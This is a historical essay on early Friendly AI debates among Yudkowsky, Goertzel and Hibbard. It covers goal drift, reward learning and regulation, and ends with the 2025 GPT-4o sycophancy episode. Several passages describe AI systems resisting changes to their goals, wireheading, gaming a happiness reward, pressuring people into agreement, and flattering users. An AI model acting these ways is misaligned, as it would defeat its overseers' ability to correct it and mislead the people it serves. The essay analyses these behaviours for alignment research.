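The strictest standard applied to the institute itself. Yudkowsky argued that it should aim for "supersaturated Friendliness" because it was trying to create a self-improving AI on purpose. An AI would meet this standard if it had as much of the structure and content of Friendliness as a mind of its intelligence could usefully represent. He thought a nonprofit had more freedom than a company to spend effort on safety. It could teach an AI his exceptionless ethical injunctions long before the AI needed them, let it avoid anything that looked even slightly unfriendly, and work on the last 10% of functionality that takes 90% of the effort. It could also do this work two or more stages of development early.

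Yudkowsky allowed a project to launch before supersaturation, because something else could go wrong while it waited. The safety gained by waiting had to be small compared with the danger of waiting, for example from a war with nanotechnological weapons or from somebody else's unfriendly AI. As an illustration, if another year of work would cut the chance of failure from 6% to 5%, while the world ran a 4% risk of destroying itself in that year, the project should launch by this test. If the year's work would cut the chance of failure from 30% to 10%, it should wait. Yudkowsky gave no outsider a say in the decision. The project itself would make both estimates, and a team that thought its rivals were reckless would have a reason to launch early.

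He asked less of companies. The right amount of Friendliness depended on how intelligent a company's AI was and would become, how well it could improve itself, and how much computing power it had. A company might not even want a very cautious AI, because its data-mining system could start arguing with the chief executive that layoffs might be unfriendly. If a company seriously believed its AI might eventually surpass humans, the institute recommended adding each structural feature one step before the programmers would need it to keep guiding the AI's growth, and implementing the 10% of Friendliness content that provides 90% of the benefit.

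For example, the company would add external reference semantics, which keep an AI's goals open to correction, before the AI could resist changes to them. Yudkowsky thought this should be possible in any existing system with explicitly stated goals.

The main purpose was forward compatibility. He didn't think any given commercial system was likely to threaten humanity, "certainly not as of April 2001", but he expected such systems to become more capable. Programmers who derive every goal from one explicit supergoal can later turn some of those goals into independent drives, but starting with scattered drives and working back to a single goal would be much harder.

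A developer can stay one step ahead only if it knows which step it is on. Yudkowsky's account of Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's self-modifying program, shows how hard this might be. When Lenat switched it on, the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible, and as far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered the program a risk. He contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists took seriously the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, although they allegedly put the odds at three in a million. Three of them later wrote a paper with calculations showing that it couldn't happen. Yudkowsky wanted people to take a planetary risk from AI as seriously. But AI developers couldn't make a comparable calculation of how much ability a hard takeoff requires, so a company could follow the rule in good faith and still be a stage late.

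Yudkowsky did not expect companies to manage all this alone. The institute hoped eventually to employ at least one "Friendship Evangelist" to help other projects with their safeguards. This person would see all of the institute's research on Friendliness but contribute nothing to its own AI, and so could sign both non-disclosure and non-use agreements. Somebody building a competing AI could hardly promise never to use what they had learned inside another company. In 2001 the institute's only expert was Yudkowsky. He offered to advise other developers but could not sign such agreements, because he expected to lead the institute's own project.

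The Evangelist would have been an adviser whom a company could ignore or dismiss at will. The agreement granting the Evangelist access might also have prevented them from warning the public about a dangerous project. The institute hoped that developers would share whatever they learned about Friendliness, as long as this gave away no trade secrets, but a company would probably prefer to keep its most serious safety problem secret.

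### The SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI

*Creating Friendly AI* also served as background for a shorter set of recommendations, the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI, which included design features that might soon become necessary for forward compatibility. In *Making HAL Your Pal*, published in *Wired* the day after the draft appeared, McCullagh (2001) reported that Yudkowsky wanted the guidelines eventually to become the equivalent of the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines. Yudkowsky told him that any fairly advanced AI project could easily implement what the institute had.

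Bill Hibbard, who had published his own analysis of how to make AI safe, objected to the wording of four of the institute's design recommendations, all about how an AI learns its own supergoal. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) challenged "changes to supergoal content" in recommendation 3, "valid" and "good" in recommendation 4, "programmers' intentions" in recommendation 5 and "mistaken" in recommendation 7. He found no rigorous standard for any of these terms, even in the institute's longer documents, and concluded that a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself. Recommendation 5 also covered causal validity semantics and required the AI to model the process that led to its creation.

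The comparison with nanotechnology is weakest when it comes to inspection. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a replicating device encrypts its blueprint, as the Foresight Institute recommended, but would find it much harder to check whether an AI has a valid idea of what is good.

In his reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was incomplete. He wrote that no guidelines he could produce at that point would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject well enough to have written them "from scratch". He could imagine rules simple enough for someone without this understanding to follow safely, but such rules might be impossible, and he certainly could not write them. This gave guidelines a much smaller role than he had described to *Wired*. The nanotechnology guidelines were useful to engineers who could not have invented them, whereas by this later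 account his own would mostly help people who already understood the subject and had little need for them. They might still have persuaded a beginner to study the problem, or reminded an expert of something.

In *'Friendly AI' now open for commentary*, a notice for the Foresight Institute, Yudkowsky invited academics and futurists to comment on the guidelines and claimed that the subject had moved from "pure speculation" to "technical speculation". One well-known researcher whom McCullagh asked for comment called the essay "worthless speculation" and wanted to see running code. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, was not at all concerned about friendliness. He thought making a system reasonably intelligent was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy.

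Two comments to a reporter are weak evidence about a whole field, but a voluntary scheme could work only if people like the commenters adopted it. The Singularity Institute had no hardware to withhold from those who refused, whereas nanotechnology developers could withhold theirs from anyone who rejected the Foresight guidelines.

### Computing power and the number of projects

Yudkowsky was in a hurry partly because computing power was growing quickly. In March 2001 a single chip performed around a billion operations per second, and chip speed was doubling every couple of years. The power of parallel machines, and of all networked computers together, was growing even faster. Nobody knew how much computing power an AI would need. Yudkowsky thought it depended on how intelligent the researchers were, because more computing power could make up for less insight. He pictured the intelligence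 required to create an AI as a slowly falling line, with the best current projects as peaks below it, and somebody would create an AI when the line reached the highest peak.

He saw no obvious reason for Friendliness to become easier in the same way, because he considered it a problem of architecture and understanding. In 2001 he thought that creating an AI took more genius than making it Friendly, so anyone who could do the first could probably do the second. As computers improved, Friendliness would become the harder task, and people would be able to build an AI without understanding enough to make it Friendly. Eventually any good hacker might build one, and on a network with a million times the power of a human brain, an AI might even appear by accident. He concluded that the best time to create a Friendly AI was shortly after AI first became feasible.

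This is a better argument for starting research on Friendliness early than for building an AI early. Yudkowsky himself distinguished the intelligence needed to invent a theory of Friendliness from the intelligence needed to apply it and to accept that it is necessary. Once someone has published a theory, less talented developers may be able to apply it. More years before the first AI would bring more computing power, which he feared, but would also give researchers more time to find such a theory.

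The number of competing projects mattered too. He expected even a project rushing towards superintelligence to spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on Friendliness. A rival that ignored Friendliness would therefore save at most about 9% of those hours, and differences in funding or talent would probably matter more.

With enormous computing power, a project could save a much larger share of its work by skipping Friendliness. Programmers could use directed evolution, which means generating many variants of a program and breeding from the best, instead of designing the AI themselves. Teaching Friendliness would then be most of the remaining work, and a project that skipped it would finish first. Yudkowsky wrote that in those circumstances humanity might survive ten competing first-rank projects, "but not a hundred".

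He gave no calculation, but a simple one shows why the number matters so much. Suppose that each project has a 95% chance of taking Friendliness seriously, independently of the others, and that one careless project is enough for disaster. The chance that every project takes care is:

Ten projects: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A hundred projects: 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

The chance of survival falls from about 60% to less than 1%. Real projects would not be independent, since their researchers read one another's work. A widely accepted theory could make them all more careful at once, which was the purpose of the Evangelist and the guidelines. But if the theory was wrong, they could all make the same mistake, and keeping the number of projects small would not help.

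### Regulation and review boards

Yudkowsky opposed a law that limited the number of projects or forced careless ones to take care, though this reasoning might seem to favour one. He expected lawmakers to enforce whichever ideas sounded most plausible to them. He thought people who imagined AIs as rebellious would see almost every feature of his design as a loophole. They would dislike an AI that can rewrite its code, or one that treats a programmer's order as evidence, so they might remove the parts that let it recover from mistakes. He accepted that Congress might come to understand his theory, but wanted to see that happen before relying on it.

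Yudkowsky's evidence, the popularity of supposedly unbreakable features, is a reason to worry about laws on how to design a mind. It is a weaker reason to worry about laws that require developers to register, keep records, report accidents or buy insurance. A law could reasonably require his own flight recorder for an AI's thoughts. An inspector would not need a complete theory of Friendliness to check that the recorder was present and working.

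Yudkowsky also considered proposals for a review board of prestigious scientists. Even a board that understood Friendliness less well than the average researcher could help if it was more competent than at least one of the leading projects, but it would cause chaos by enforcing its ideas on all the others. He preferred to trust the process that gives the smartest researchers the most advanced projects. He asked why a committee that could not solve the problem of AI would be able to solve the problem of Friendliness.

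A board could meet his condition quite easily if there were many projects. Among a hundred leading projects, at least one would probably be less competent than almost any board, and by his own argument a single careless project is most dangerous in a crowded race. The case for a board therefore gets stronger as the number of projects grows. But a board that dictated designs would spread its mistakes to every project. It would interfere less if it could only delay dangerous experiments, though it might still give the lead to a project outside its authority.

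Doubt about a team's competence is only one reason for outside review. A brilliant team may be in a hurry, or too fond of its own theory to notice a flaw, and an outsider can ask for evidence that an AI is safe without being able to build one. Hibbard's objection in 2003 was also about motives, since he thought it dangerous to trust the good intentions of individuals.

By his own reasoning, Yudkowsky could also rely on the ablest researchers only temporarily, because more computing power lets less able people succeed at building AI. He acknowledged that funding might come to matter more than intelligence, in which case safety would depend on how widely a workable theory had spread. Skill at building AI also doesn't guarantee concern about Friendliness. Halevy, a capable researcher, expected the problem to be easy, for example.

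Yudkowsky's most careful objection to a Friendliness law was that no law could both be objectively checkable in court and guarantee a Friendly AI. He thought an inspector could check, with some difficulty, whether a project used external reference semantics or causal validity semantics. But he saw no way to verify "unity of will", the agreement between an AI and its programmers about safeguards, or to prove that the programmers had not deceived themselves in what they taught the AI. He argued that surface features were no guide, because people had often advertised programs as having the same neural architecture as the human brain when even a comparison to an earthworm's brain would have been generous. He compared a Friendliness law to one requiring modular code, which divides a program into largely self-contained parts. Under such a law, a programmer who doesn't understand modularity would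 produce code that only looks modular.

He was probably right, but this is a very demanding standard. The same document's FAQ says that nothing is perfectly safe and that the aim is to minimise risk. By that reasoning, a law that reduced the risk would be worth considering even if it guaranteed nothing. His better point is that a bad law can increase the risk. A developer that passes an official test may stop looking for problems outside the test, and an official theory could slow the search for a better one. He applied this to his own theory too. Even if it were close to optimal, he saw no good way to enforce it and expected politics to get in the way of improving it.

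He preferred informal pressure from people who were free to judge how well a project was doing. They could use lists of design features, test problems and performance measures, as long as they did not rely on these alone. This is fairly close to outside evaluation without the power to compel. He did not say who would evaluate projects, how they would get access, or what would happen if a project ignored them.

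### The case against relinquishment

Yudkowsky thought Bill Joy's proposal to give up certain dangerous technologies would fail. He distinguished "catalytic" technologies such as AI and nanotechnology from others such as cloning. Opponents of cloning can succeed by keeping it rare, but opponents of AI would have to prevent anyone, anywhere, from developing it even once. He suggested that they first get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. If most countries banned AI but computers kept improving, it would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of a lone hacker.

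He also argued that a failed attempt would do harm. A ban would move the work out of public view, stop academics from spreading the theory of Friendliness, and give an advantage to groups that cared less about safety. Even a campaign that never changed the law could spread the idea that AI is evil, and so make people more likely to favour restraints over good goals. He could imagine a better campaign that criticised researchers instead of AIs and was a little harder on careless projects, but he thought hoping for one "verges on fantasy".

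This reflected Yudkowsky's worry about how people react to extreme danger. He borrowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "existential risk" for a risk of wiping out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limiting its potential. Bostrom had ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven possible causes of sudden extinction. Yudkowsky thought that someone who found all such risks equally unacceptable might choose a plan with a 5% chance of no risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk over a plan with a definite 20% risk. The overall chance of catastrophe under the first plan is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%.

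With these numbers, relinquishment would have to succeed at least 78% of the time to be the safer choice. The result depends mostly on the assumed 90% risk if relinquishment fails. If the risk after a failed attempt were only 20%, trying would not make things less safe. Yudkowsky had reasons to expect a failed attempt to make matters worse, but he had no way to estimate by how much.

A ban might also succeed for a while. Yudkowsky replied that delaying AI by a few years makes sense only if the delay is worth letting somebody outside the ban develop it first. Whether it is worth that depends on what researchers could learn about Friendliness in the meantime and on who could build an AI in secret. His lone hacker scenario assumes that cheap computers will eventually be enough to build one. Hibbard expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations,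 and a government would be much more likely to find those.

### Selective support

Yudkowsky recommended that anyone who wanted to influence which technology came first choose the one they liked and support its development. Supporters of a law achieve little until they have enough political power to pass it, but a supporter of a research project can do some good immediately. He cited the institute's own project and its efforts to persuade other developers as examples. Others could contribute by supporting the institute or working independently.

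He put AI ahead of nanotechnology because an AI can have a conscience. A Friendly AI of roughly human ability could work on defences against dangerous nanotechnology and refuse to design weapons. One working for the advertising company DoubleClick might refuse to target anyone with cigarette advertisements. He therefore argued that success with AI would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the risk from AI.

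Selective support also depended on public opinion. Yudkowsky thought that public approval would speed up AI relative to other technologies. He thought it might also help nonprofit projects catch up with commercial ones, because philanthropists pay more attention to public opinion. He saw this as an advantage only if nonprofit projects were actually more careful.

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, which Yudkowsky cited for the term, Bostrom recommended a similar policy called differential technological development. It involves slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. Both men cared about the order in which technologies arrive, but Bostrom's policy allows for slowing a technology down, whereas Yudkowsky expected most attempts to slow AI to backfire. Someone who followed Bostrom could support a restriction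 on AI if it gave researchers more time to work on Friendliness.

This difference matters because supporting Friendly AI meant supporting both a theory of safe goals and the seed AI that the institute planned to build with those goals. Progress on the theory could help everyone, but progress on general intelligence might also help a careless project. A donor who wanted to speed up only the theory would need to fund it separately. Selective support also offers no way to stop a dangerous rival. The institute had an obvious financial interest in recommending it.

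### How much depends on a hard takeoff

Whether takeoff is hard matters most to Yudkowsky's assumption that a single first AI would settle everything. If one project's AI becomes superintelligent within weeks, the skill of that project's team may decide the outcome, and a board might do more harm by interfering with that team than good by correcting the others. If many AIs improve over years, projects behind the leader will also put AIs into the world, and their mistakes will matter too. Regulators could then learn from early accidents, and an imperfect law would be more valuable because a single failure would not necessarily be final.

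Some of his other arguments still apply if takeoff is slow. A court would find it hard to examine an AI's motives however slowly the AI had developed, although people would have more time to invent better tests. A worldwide ban would be difficult at any speed because its success depends mainly on the price of computing and on international agreement. A failed ban could be less serious, though, because falling a few years behind a country that ignored it need not be fatal if a small lead does not quickly become permanent.

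The speed of the takeoff also affects who benefits. Yudkowsky imagined that after a hard takeoff, a Friendly superintelligence would offer each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the solar system, or the choice of staying on Earth. He wrote that the Singularity many people feared, one that benefits only the rich, could happen only if it were slow and there were no Friendly AI. In a slow takeoff, people would have to settle questions of ownership and access long before such a superintelligence existed, and governments routinely handle these questions.

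Yudkowsky came close to accepting this in his 2003 reply to Hibbard. He said he was not worried about programs that belonged to powerful organisations and had major social effects but could not rapidly improve themselves. If government officials could understand the choices involved and the public disagreed about them, he "might indeed write it off as ordinary politics".

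## Rival designs, 2001 to 2004

Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard agreed with Yudkowsky that a machine far more intelligent than people could endanger them and that fixed rules like Asimov's would not make it safe, but neither accepted his solution. Goertzel doubted that an AI could keep Friendliness as its supergoal while rewriting itself. Hibbard, a visualisation researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to reward machines for making people happy and let the machines learn the rest.

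### Friendliness in Novamente

By 2002 Goertzel was building an AI system called Novamente, which stored what it knew as a network of nodes and links. Yudkowsky asked him to describe its goals, and in March Goertzel posted part of a draft book chapter to the SL4 list. In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) explained that one node stood for the goal of maximising Friendliness. Novamente had no built-in hierarchy of goals, but its programmers could come close to Yudkowsky's arrangement by constantly feeding activation to the Friendliness node and encouraging the system to represent its other goals as subgoals of that one.

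Goertzel was not sure that such a system would stay Friendly. The AI might rewrite itself, meaning to preserve Friendliness, but make a small mistake that left it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. He thought a mistake like this was almost inevitable at some point. The AI would then use its slightly wrong idea of Friendliness to guide the next rewrite, which might add another mistake. It could drift away from Friendliness this way without ever deciding to give it up, because at every step it would be doing its best by its current standard.

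Goertzel thought an obvious fix, giving the AI an added goal of keeping its concept of Friendliness from changing much, would be extremely hard to enforce, because each concept in Novamente got its meaning from its links to all the others. For example, if the AI's concept of a person narrowed to exclude people in comas, a goal of helping people would cover fewer of them, even though nobody had changed the goal itself.

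He suggested that the AI might keep a human idea of Friendliness only by continuing to deal with friendly humans. People who regularly talk to one another tend to keep the same definitions, which is a large part of what a culture does, and an AI in a human community might do the same. He admitted that this was not certain to work. It seems most promising for an AI of roughly human ability. A much more intelligent AI might change its companions' definitions more than they changed its own, and they could all end up agreeing on a concept far from the original one.

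### Abstract and concrete values

Goertzel (2002) made a broader case in May, in the essay *Thoughts on AI Morality*. It relied on the "dual network", a structure he had proposed in his 1990s books as essential to minds. In a dual network, concepts form both a hierarchy, with more abstract concepts higher up, and a web of sideways associations. The part of the mind that handles an abstract concept, such as "animal", also has a good deal of control over the parts that handle the concepts below it, such as "dog" and "horse". Goertzel expected complex systems to move towards this structure even if they started with a different one.

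On this view, Yudkowsky's goal system puts values in the wrong order. Friendliness to humans is at the top, though it concerns a single species, and something as general as creating new ideas has value only as a means to it. Goertzel inferred that self-modification would eventually push an AI's values into dual-network form, and that an AI with Friendliness at the top would almost certainly go through a total upheaval on the way. He also thought Friendliness was an unnatural top value for a mind very unlike a human one. An AI that valued life in general might treat valuing human life as one derived rule among many, much as people treat valuing cows.

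He did not expect an AI to arrive at human morality by itself. Human cultures share a biology and still disagree about issues like capital punishment, so he thought it would be foolish to expect a machine built on other principles to share any particular culture's rules. Its makers would have to supply the values, which he sorted into Easy and Hard by how easily a programmer could build them in. The Easy values included creating new patterns, keeping a diverse set of patterns, and preserving old ones that had proved useful, all of which a program can measure mathematically. The Hard values concerned life and happiness, which a young AI would have no concept of.

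Goertzel therefore wanted to program the Easy values into the top of the hierarchy and teach the Hard ones underneath. Novamente had a PleasureNode, a rough equivalent of the signals that carry pleasure into a human brain, and its simplest goal was to increase that node's satisfaction. The programmers wired the node to respond to the Easy values. To teach the Hard values, teachers would repeatedly use a control to raise the system's pleasure directly when it was in the presence of living things or happy people. This would work much better if the system could see and hear them, but Novamente had no suitable senses yet, and Goertzel had put off adding them for at least a couple of years.

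He considered waiting until the AI had formed its own concept of human happiness and then connecting that concept to the PleasureNode. But Novamente spread most concepts over many nodes and links, so the programmers would struggle to find the right concept, and connecting it might distort it. He also expected the AI's later self-modifications to undo such changes.

Goertzel had already found that his early prototypes could not rely on Yudkowsky's single supergoal alone. They also needed a built-in goal of keeping themselves healthy, because a simple system has to treat using up all its memory as bad immediately, without first working out that a crash would be bad for other beings in the long run. Goertzel thought designers might be able to remove this goal later. His experience suggests that deriving every goal from one supergoal is impractical for a weak AI, but it leaves open whether a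 more capable one could do so.

The plan might make an AI's values last longer without making people much safer. An AI could create and preserve a great many patterns without any humans around. Goertzel worried that an AI might become superhuman at mathematics or weather data without learning to tell whether a person was happy, and he gave the Hard values only "a prayer of survival". His premise is also questionable. He thought protecting children was probably a basic human value, and it is about as concrete as Friendliness, so a mind can apparently keep a concrete value near the top. Humans can't rewrite their own brains, though, so he might still be right about minds that can. An AI able to edit itself could also set its PleasureNode to the maximum, which is the wireheading problem Yudkowsky had tried to design out.

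### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky (2002) answered on SL4 within days, arguing in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality* that Goertzel had confused how categories nest with how events lead to one another. "Furniture" is more abstract than "chair", but nobody buys a chair as a means to furniture. He thought that goals tend to concern what psychologists call basic-level categories, which are roughly the most abstract categories a person can still picture, such as "chair" but not "furniture". He also thought that much of Friendliness was already at this level for humans, and that an AI might soon come to see its key concepts in the same way.

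He added that he saw no great difficulty in stabilising even a very abstract supergoal. The AI would need known links between the abstract categories and concrete ones, and continued feedback, even if only from a programmer pressing a yes/no button. His point about categories seriously weakens Goertzel's inference, because a concept's level of abstraction has little bearing on whether it can be a goal. It doesn't show that Friendliness would last, because that also depends on the feedback continuing and on the AI still treating it as a reason to change its mind.

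The two men had argued about this more directly three days earlier. Goertzel compared a goal system to the weather, saying that people used to make plausible arguments about the stability of weather systems until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known and showed that such intuitions were unreliable. He expected the real study of goal stability to begin only when researchers had AIs of about chimpanzee intelligence to experiment on. Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI would be a mind making choices, and that anyone who saw its self-improvement as random drift would miss "the forces that make it more than random drift". He also warned against simply expecting the AI to choose well, since its designers would have to build whatever made it do so.

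### The arithmetic of drift

A simple calculation shows why Goertzel was worried. The numbers are illustrative and come from neither man. Suppose that an AI rewrites itself 1,000 times, and that each rewrite has a 0.999 chance of leaving its goal intact, whatever happened in the others. The chance that the goal survives them all is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An AI that is 99.9% reliable at each step is therefore more likely than not to lose its goal. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that nothing corrects them, and the result changes greatly if either assumption fails.

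Suppose first that all the errors have one cause. The AI might check every rewrite with the same method, which has a 0.999 chance of being sound. If the method is sound, it protects the goal every time, so the goal's chance of survival is 0.999 whether the AI rewrites itself ten times or a million times.

Correction matters about as much. If the AI or its programmers notice and reverse nine out of ten damaging errors before the next rewrite, the chance of lasting damage per rewrite falls from 0.001 to 0.0001:

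0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

If they catch 99 out of 100, the figure is about 0.99.

Goertzel, however, was describing gradual drift rather than the sudden loss of a goal. If each rewrite shifts the concept of Friendliness by one unit in a random direction, the shifts partly cancel, and after 1,000 rewrites the concept will typically be about 32 units (the square root of 1,000) from its starting point. If every shift goes the same way, it will be 1,000 units away. But if something removes a tenth of the accumulated error before each new shift, the distance levels off at ten units even when every shift goes the same way.

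The dispute is therefore about whether anything would correct the AI's mistakes, and Goertzel had good reason for doubt. The mistake he described damages the AI's ability to judge Friendliness, which it would need to find the mistake. Yudkowsky's AI treats its goals as hypotheses, so a damaged idea of Friendliness is still an error it aims to find. According to the Alignment Forum's summary of the design, the AI also needs knowledge, adequate foresight and several layers of checks to recognise its mistakes. A rewrite could damage those too. Goertzel's community of friendly humans would be a check outside the AI, for as long as the AI paid attention to them.

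Yudkowsky (2008) later wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that he wanted techniques strong enough to guarantee an AI's values through a billion successive self-modifications. For the values to have a 99% chance of surviving that many, the failure rate per rewrite could be at most about one in a hundred billion, assuming errors were independent and uncorrected. He expected an AI built without deep insight to go through a period in which haphazard improvements might change its values, until it became clever enough to guarantee its own rewrites and its values froze forever. He thereby conceded a good deal to Goertzel about the early stages.

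The philosopher Nick Bostrom sided with Yudkowsky in making friendliness the top goal. His 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" proposed giving a superintelligence philanthropic values, with friendliness above all other goals. He argued that it would not deliberately rid itself of that goal, just as a friend would not try to become someone who wants to hurt you. This argument does not cover the unnoticed mistakes that concerned Goertzel. Bostrom left open how to define friendliness and how to divide it among different people and other creatures.

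### Hibbard's learned happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) rejected laws for machines because laws are ambiguous and somebody has to judge how they apply. He imagined "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries out behaviours and learns to repeat those that bring a reward. He reasoned that a machine rewarded for human happiness would learn to do whatever made people happy.

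Under Hibbard's plan, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into a much more intelligent machine as its source of reward. That machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and its predictions would count as rewards too. Hibbard called the resulting attitude unconditional love for all humans.

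He knew that the obvious measure, average happiness, was dangerous. For example, if nine people score 8 out of 10 and a tenth scores 2, the average is 7.4, and killing the unhappy person raises it to 8. He wanted the machine to behave more like a mother, who values each of her children and puts her effort where it is needed. He also opposed giving it a desire for human company, in case people wanted to be left alone. It could instead be rewarded for being wanted, so that it would try to be good company without forcing itself on anyone.

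In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* (2002), Hibbard explained how such a machine could look beyond immediate pleasure. A reward often arrives long after the behaviour that earned it, with many other actions in between, so a learner has to work out which action led to the reward. Hibbard proposed using simulation to solve this problem. A chess player can learn by imagining sequences of moves and their results, without having to play and lose every game. Likewise, a machine that could simulate people's lives in detail could learn which actions lead to lasting happiness.

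He wanted the machine to have no self-interested values except those it derived from serving people, such as wanting more accurate simulations. Its first teachers would have to be sane people of good will, because it would learn from them how to balance one person's happiness against another's. He also wanted the law to require these values in every intelligent machine, and he and Yudkowsky argued about that separately in 2003.

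### Goals that freeze

Yudkowsky's first objection, in December 2002, was almost the reverse of Goertzel's. Yudkowsky argued that a machine trained by rewards would stop learning new goals as soon as it could modify itself. His reasoning was the same as for the AI that paints cars green. The part of the machine that processes rewards exists to change its goals, so the machine would judge that part harmful to its present goals and remove it.

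Hibbard replied that no brain could do without reinforcement learning unless it could predict the universe perfectly. He was content for the machine to resist changing its values, since this would keep it serving human happiness. He suggested asking any sane mother whether she would modify her brain to stop loving her children. He also noted that Goertzel had raised the opposite objection, that the values might drift.

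The objections are more compatible than this suggests, because an AI's goals could drift while it was still unskilled and become fixed once it was skilled. Omohundro (2008) later argued that almost all self-improving systems would come to protect their goals from modification, which supports Yudkowsky's prediction. Such protection would help Hibbard's design only if human happiness is the right goal and the machine has learned it correctly.

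Yudkowsky asked Hibbard what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted, and how the machine would recover from its programmers' philosophical mistakes. Hibbard answered that getting what he wanted made him happy, and that people should approach the most powerful machines slowly and carefully. The first answer is inadequate because many people want things that will never make them happy, such as having their money used in a particular way after they die. A machine that valued only happiness would have no reason to respect such wishes.

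### The smiling faces

The better-known objection is that the machine might learn the wrong thing. In May 2003 Yudkowsky wrote that a machine rewarded for happy human expressions could satisfy itself with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work until it had the physical power to replace people with the mannequins. In a 2006 draft book chapter he put the objection more memorably, asking whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

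He illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army, which he told most fully in a later essay, *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In the story, researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly. But in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The test photographs could not reveal this because the tanks in them had also been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

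The story may not be true. Yudkowsky (2012) conceded in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that he could find no first-hand report of it. Colin Allen, who wrote a commentary on that chapter, remembered hearing it more than 25 years earlier and did not think it shed much light on how to build a Friendly AI.

The mathematics does not depend on the Army example. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. A concept such as "smile" divides these images into those that fit and those that don't, so there are 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible concepts. An enormous number of them will agree with any practical number of labelled examples, and which one a machine learns depends on how it generalises. Tiny molecular faces would not appear among the examples, because nobody could make them while the machine was in training.

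Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, thought the objection contradicted itself because it required an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. He pointed out that even simple neural networks could learn the difference, and that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do. He also complained that he had never proposed using the kind of network in the tank story.

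Yudkowsky answered that a more capable network trained on the same tank photographs would have made the same mistake, which is a mistake only relative to what the programmers intended. An AI does not review its own code and reject it if it is wrong, he wrote, because the AI is the code. A superintelligence could therefore recognize that a molecular smiley is not a person and still get its reward from it. The charge of contradiction fails because it confuses what a machine can recognize with what it has learned to pursue.

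Hibbard's call for a better recogniser still has some merit, since one trained on more varied examples would have fewer faults. In a further reply, he also complained that Yudkowsky was relying on specific examples and had not demonstrated a general problem. The complaint is partly fair, because Yudkowsky's argument shows that training examples cannot guarantee the right concept, but not that the machine would pick a disastrous one. Still, a designer who means to give that machine control over people's lives would want more than the absence of a proof that it will go wrong.

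### The two-layer revision

By 2006 Hibbard had changed the design and wanted Yudkowsky to criticise the newer version. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) replaced the fixed recogniser with one that would keep learning. In one layer, learning processes would recognise humans and their happiness, and would earn rewards when the people they currently recognised agreed with them. In the other, processes would learn how to act in the world, and would earn rewards for happiness as the first layer defined it. If the recogniser mistook a nervous grin for joy, people could correct it and it would improve.

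He also changed how the machine would add up people's happiness. It would give heavy weight to the long term, so that it would not trade people's future for immediate pleasure, and it would weigh unhappiness more than happiness. The dead would still be counted, at maximum unhappiness. In the ten-person example, killing the unhappy person would now lower the average from 7.4 to 7.2, if the scale starts at zero. But this rule gives the machine a strong reason to keep alive people who want to die, and perhaps to prevent births, since each new person who dies would add a permanent loss.

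Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions. In *Magical Categories* he wrote that the new machine might mass-produce objects that, to it, resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. The revision helps correct honest mistakes that people can see and describe, which the original could not correct at all. But the machine uses its current idea of a human to decide whose agreement counts, so if that idea goes wrong, it will count the agreement of the wrong things when correcting the idea. A machine could also get people to agree by persuading or pressuring them, without improving its understanding of happiness.

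Hibbard eventually gave up the design for another reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that the AI would maximise its reward by altering people so that they were easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiling-faces argument but called it moot. His own objection is stronger in one respect, because it applies even if the machine recognises humans and their satisfaction perfectly. The altered people would be real, and so would their satisfaction.

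### A flattering chatbot in 2025

Developers have since trained widely used AI systems partly on human approval, and in April 2025 this went wrong in public. On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered through ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy", the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

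The case supports the general worry about Hibbard's proposal. The ratings were a sign of whether an answer had helped, and training favoured answers that were rated well but did not always help. The case also raises a problem for his two-layer revision, since a thumbs-up is a form of human agreement, and people sometimes agree with whatever flatters them.

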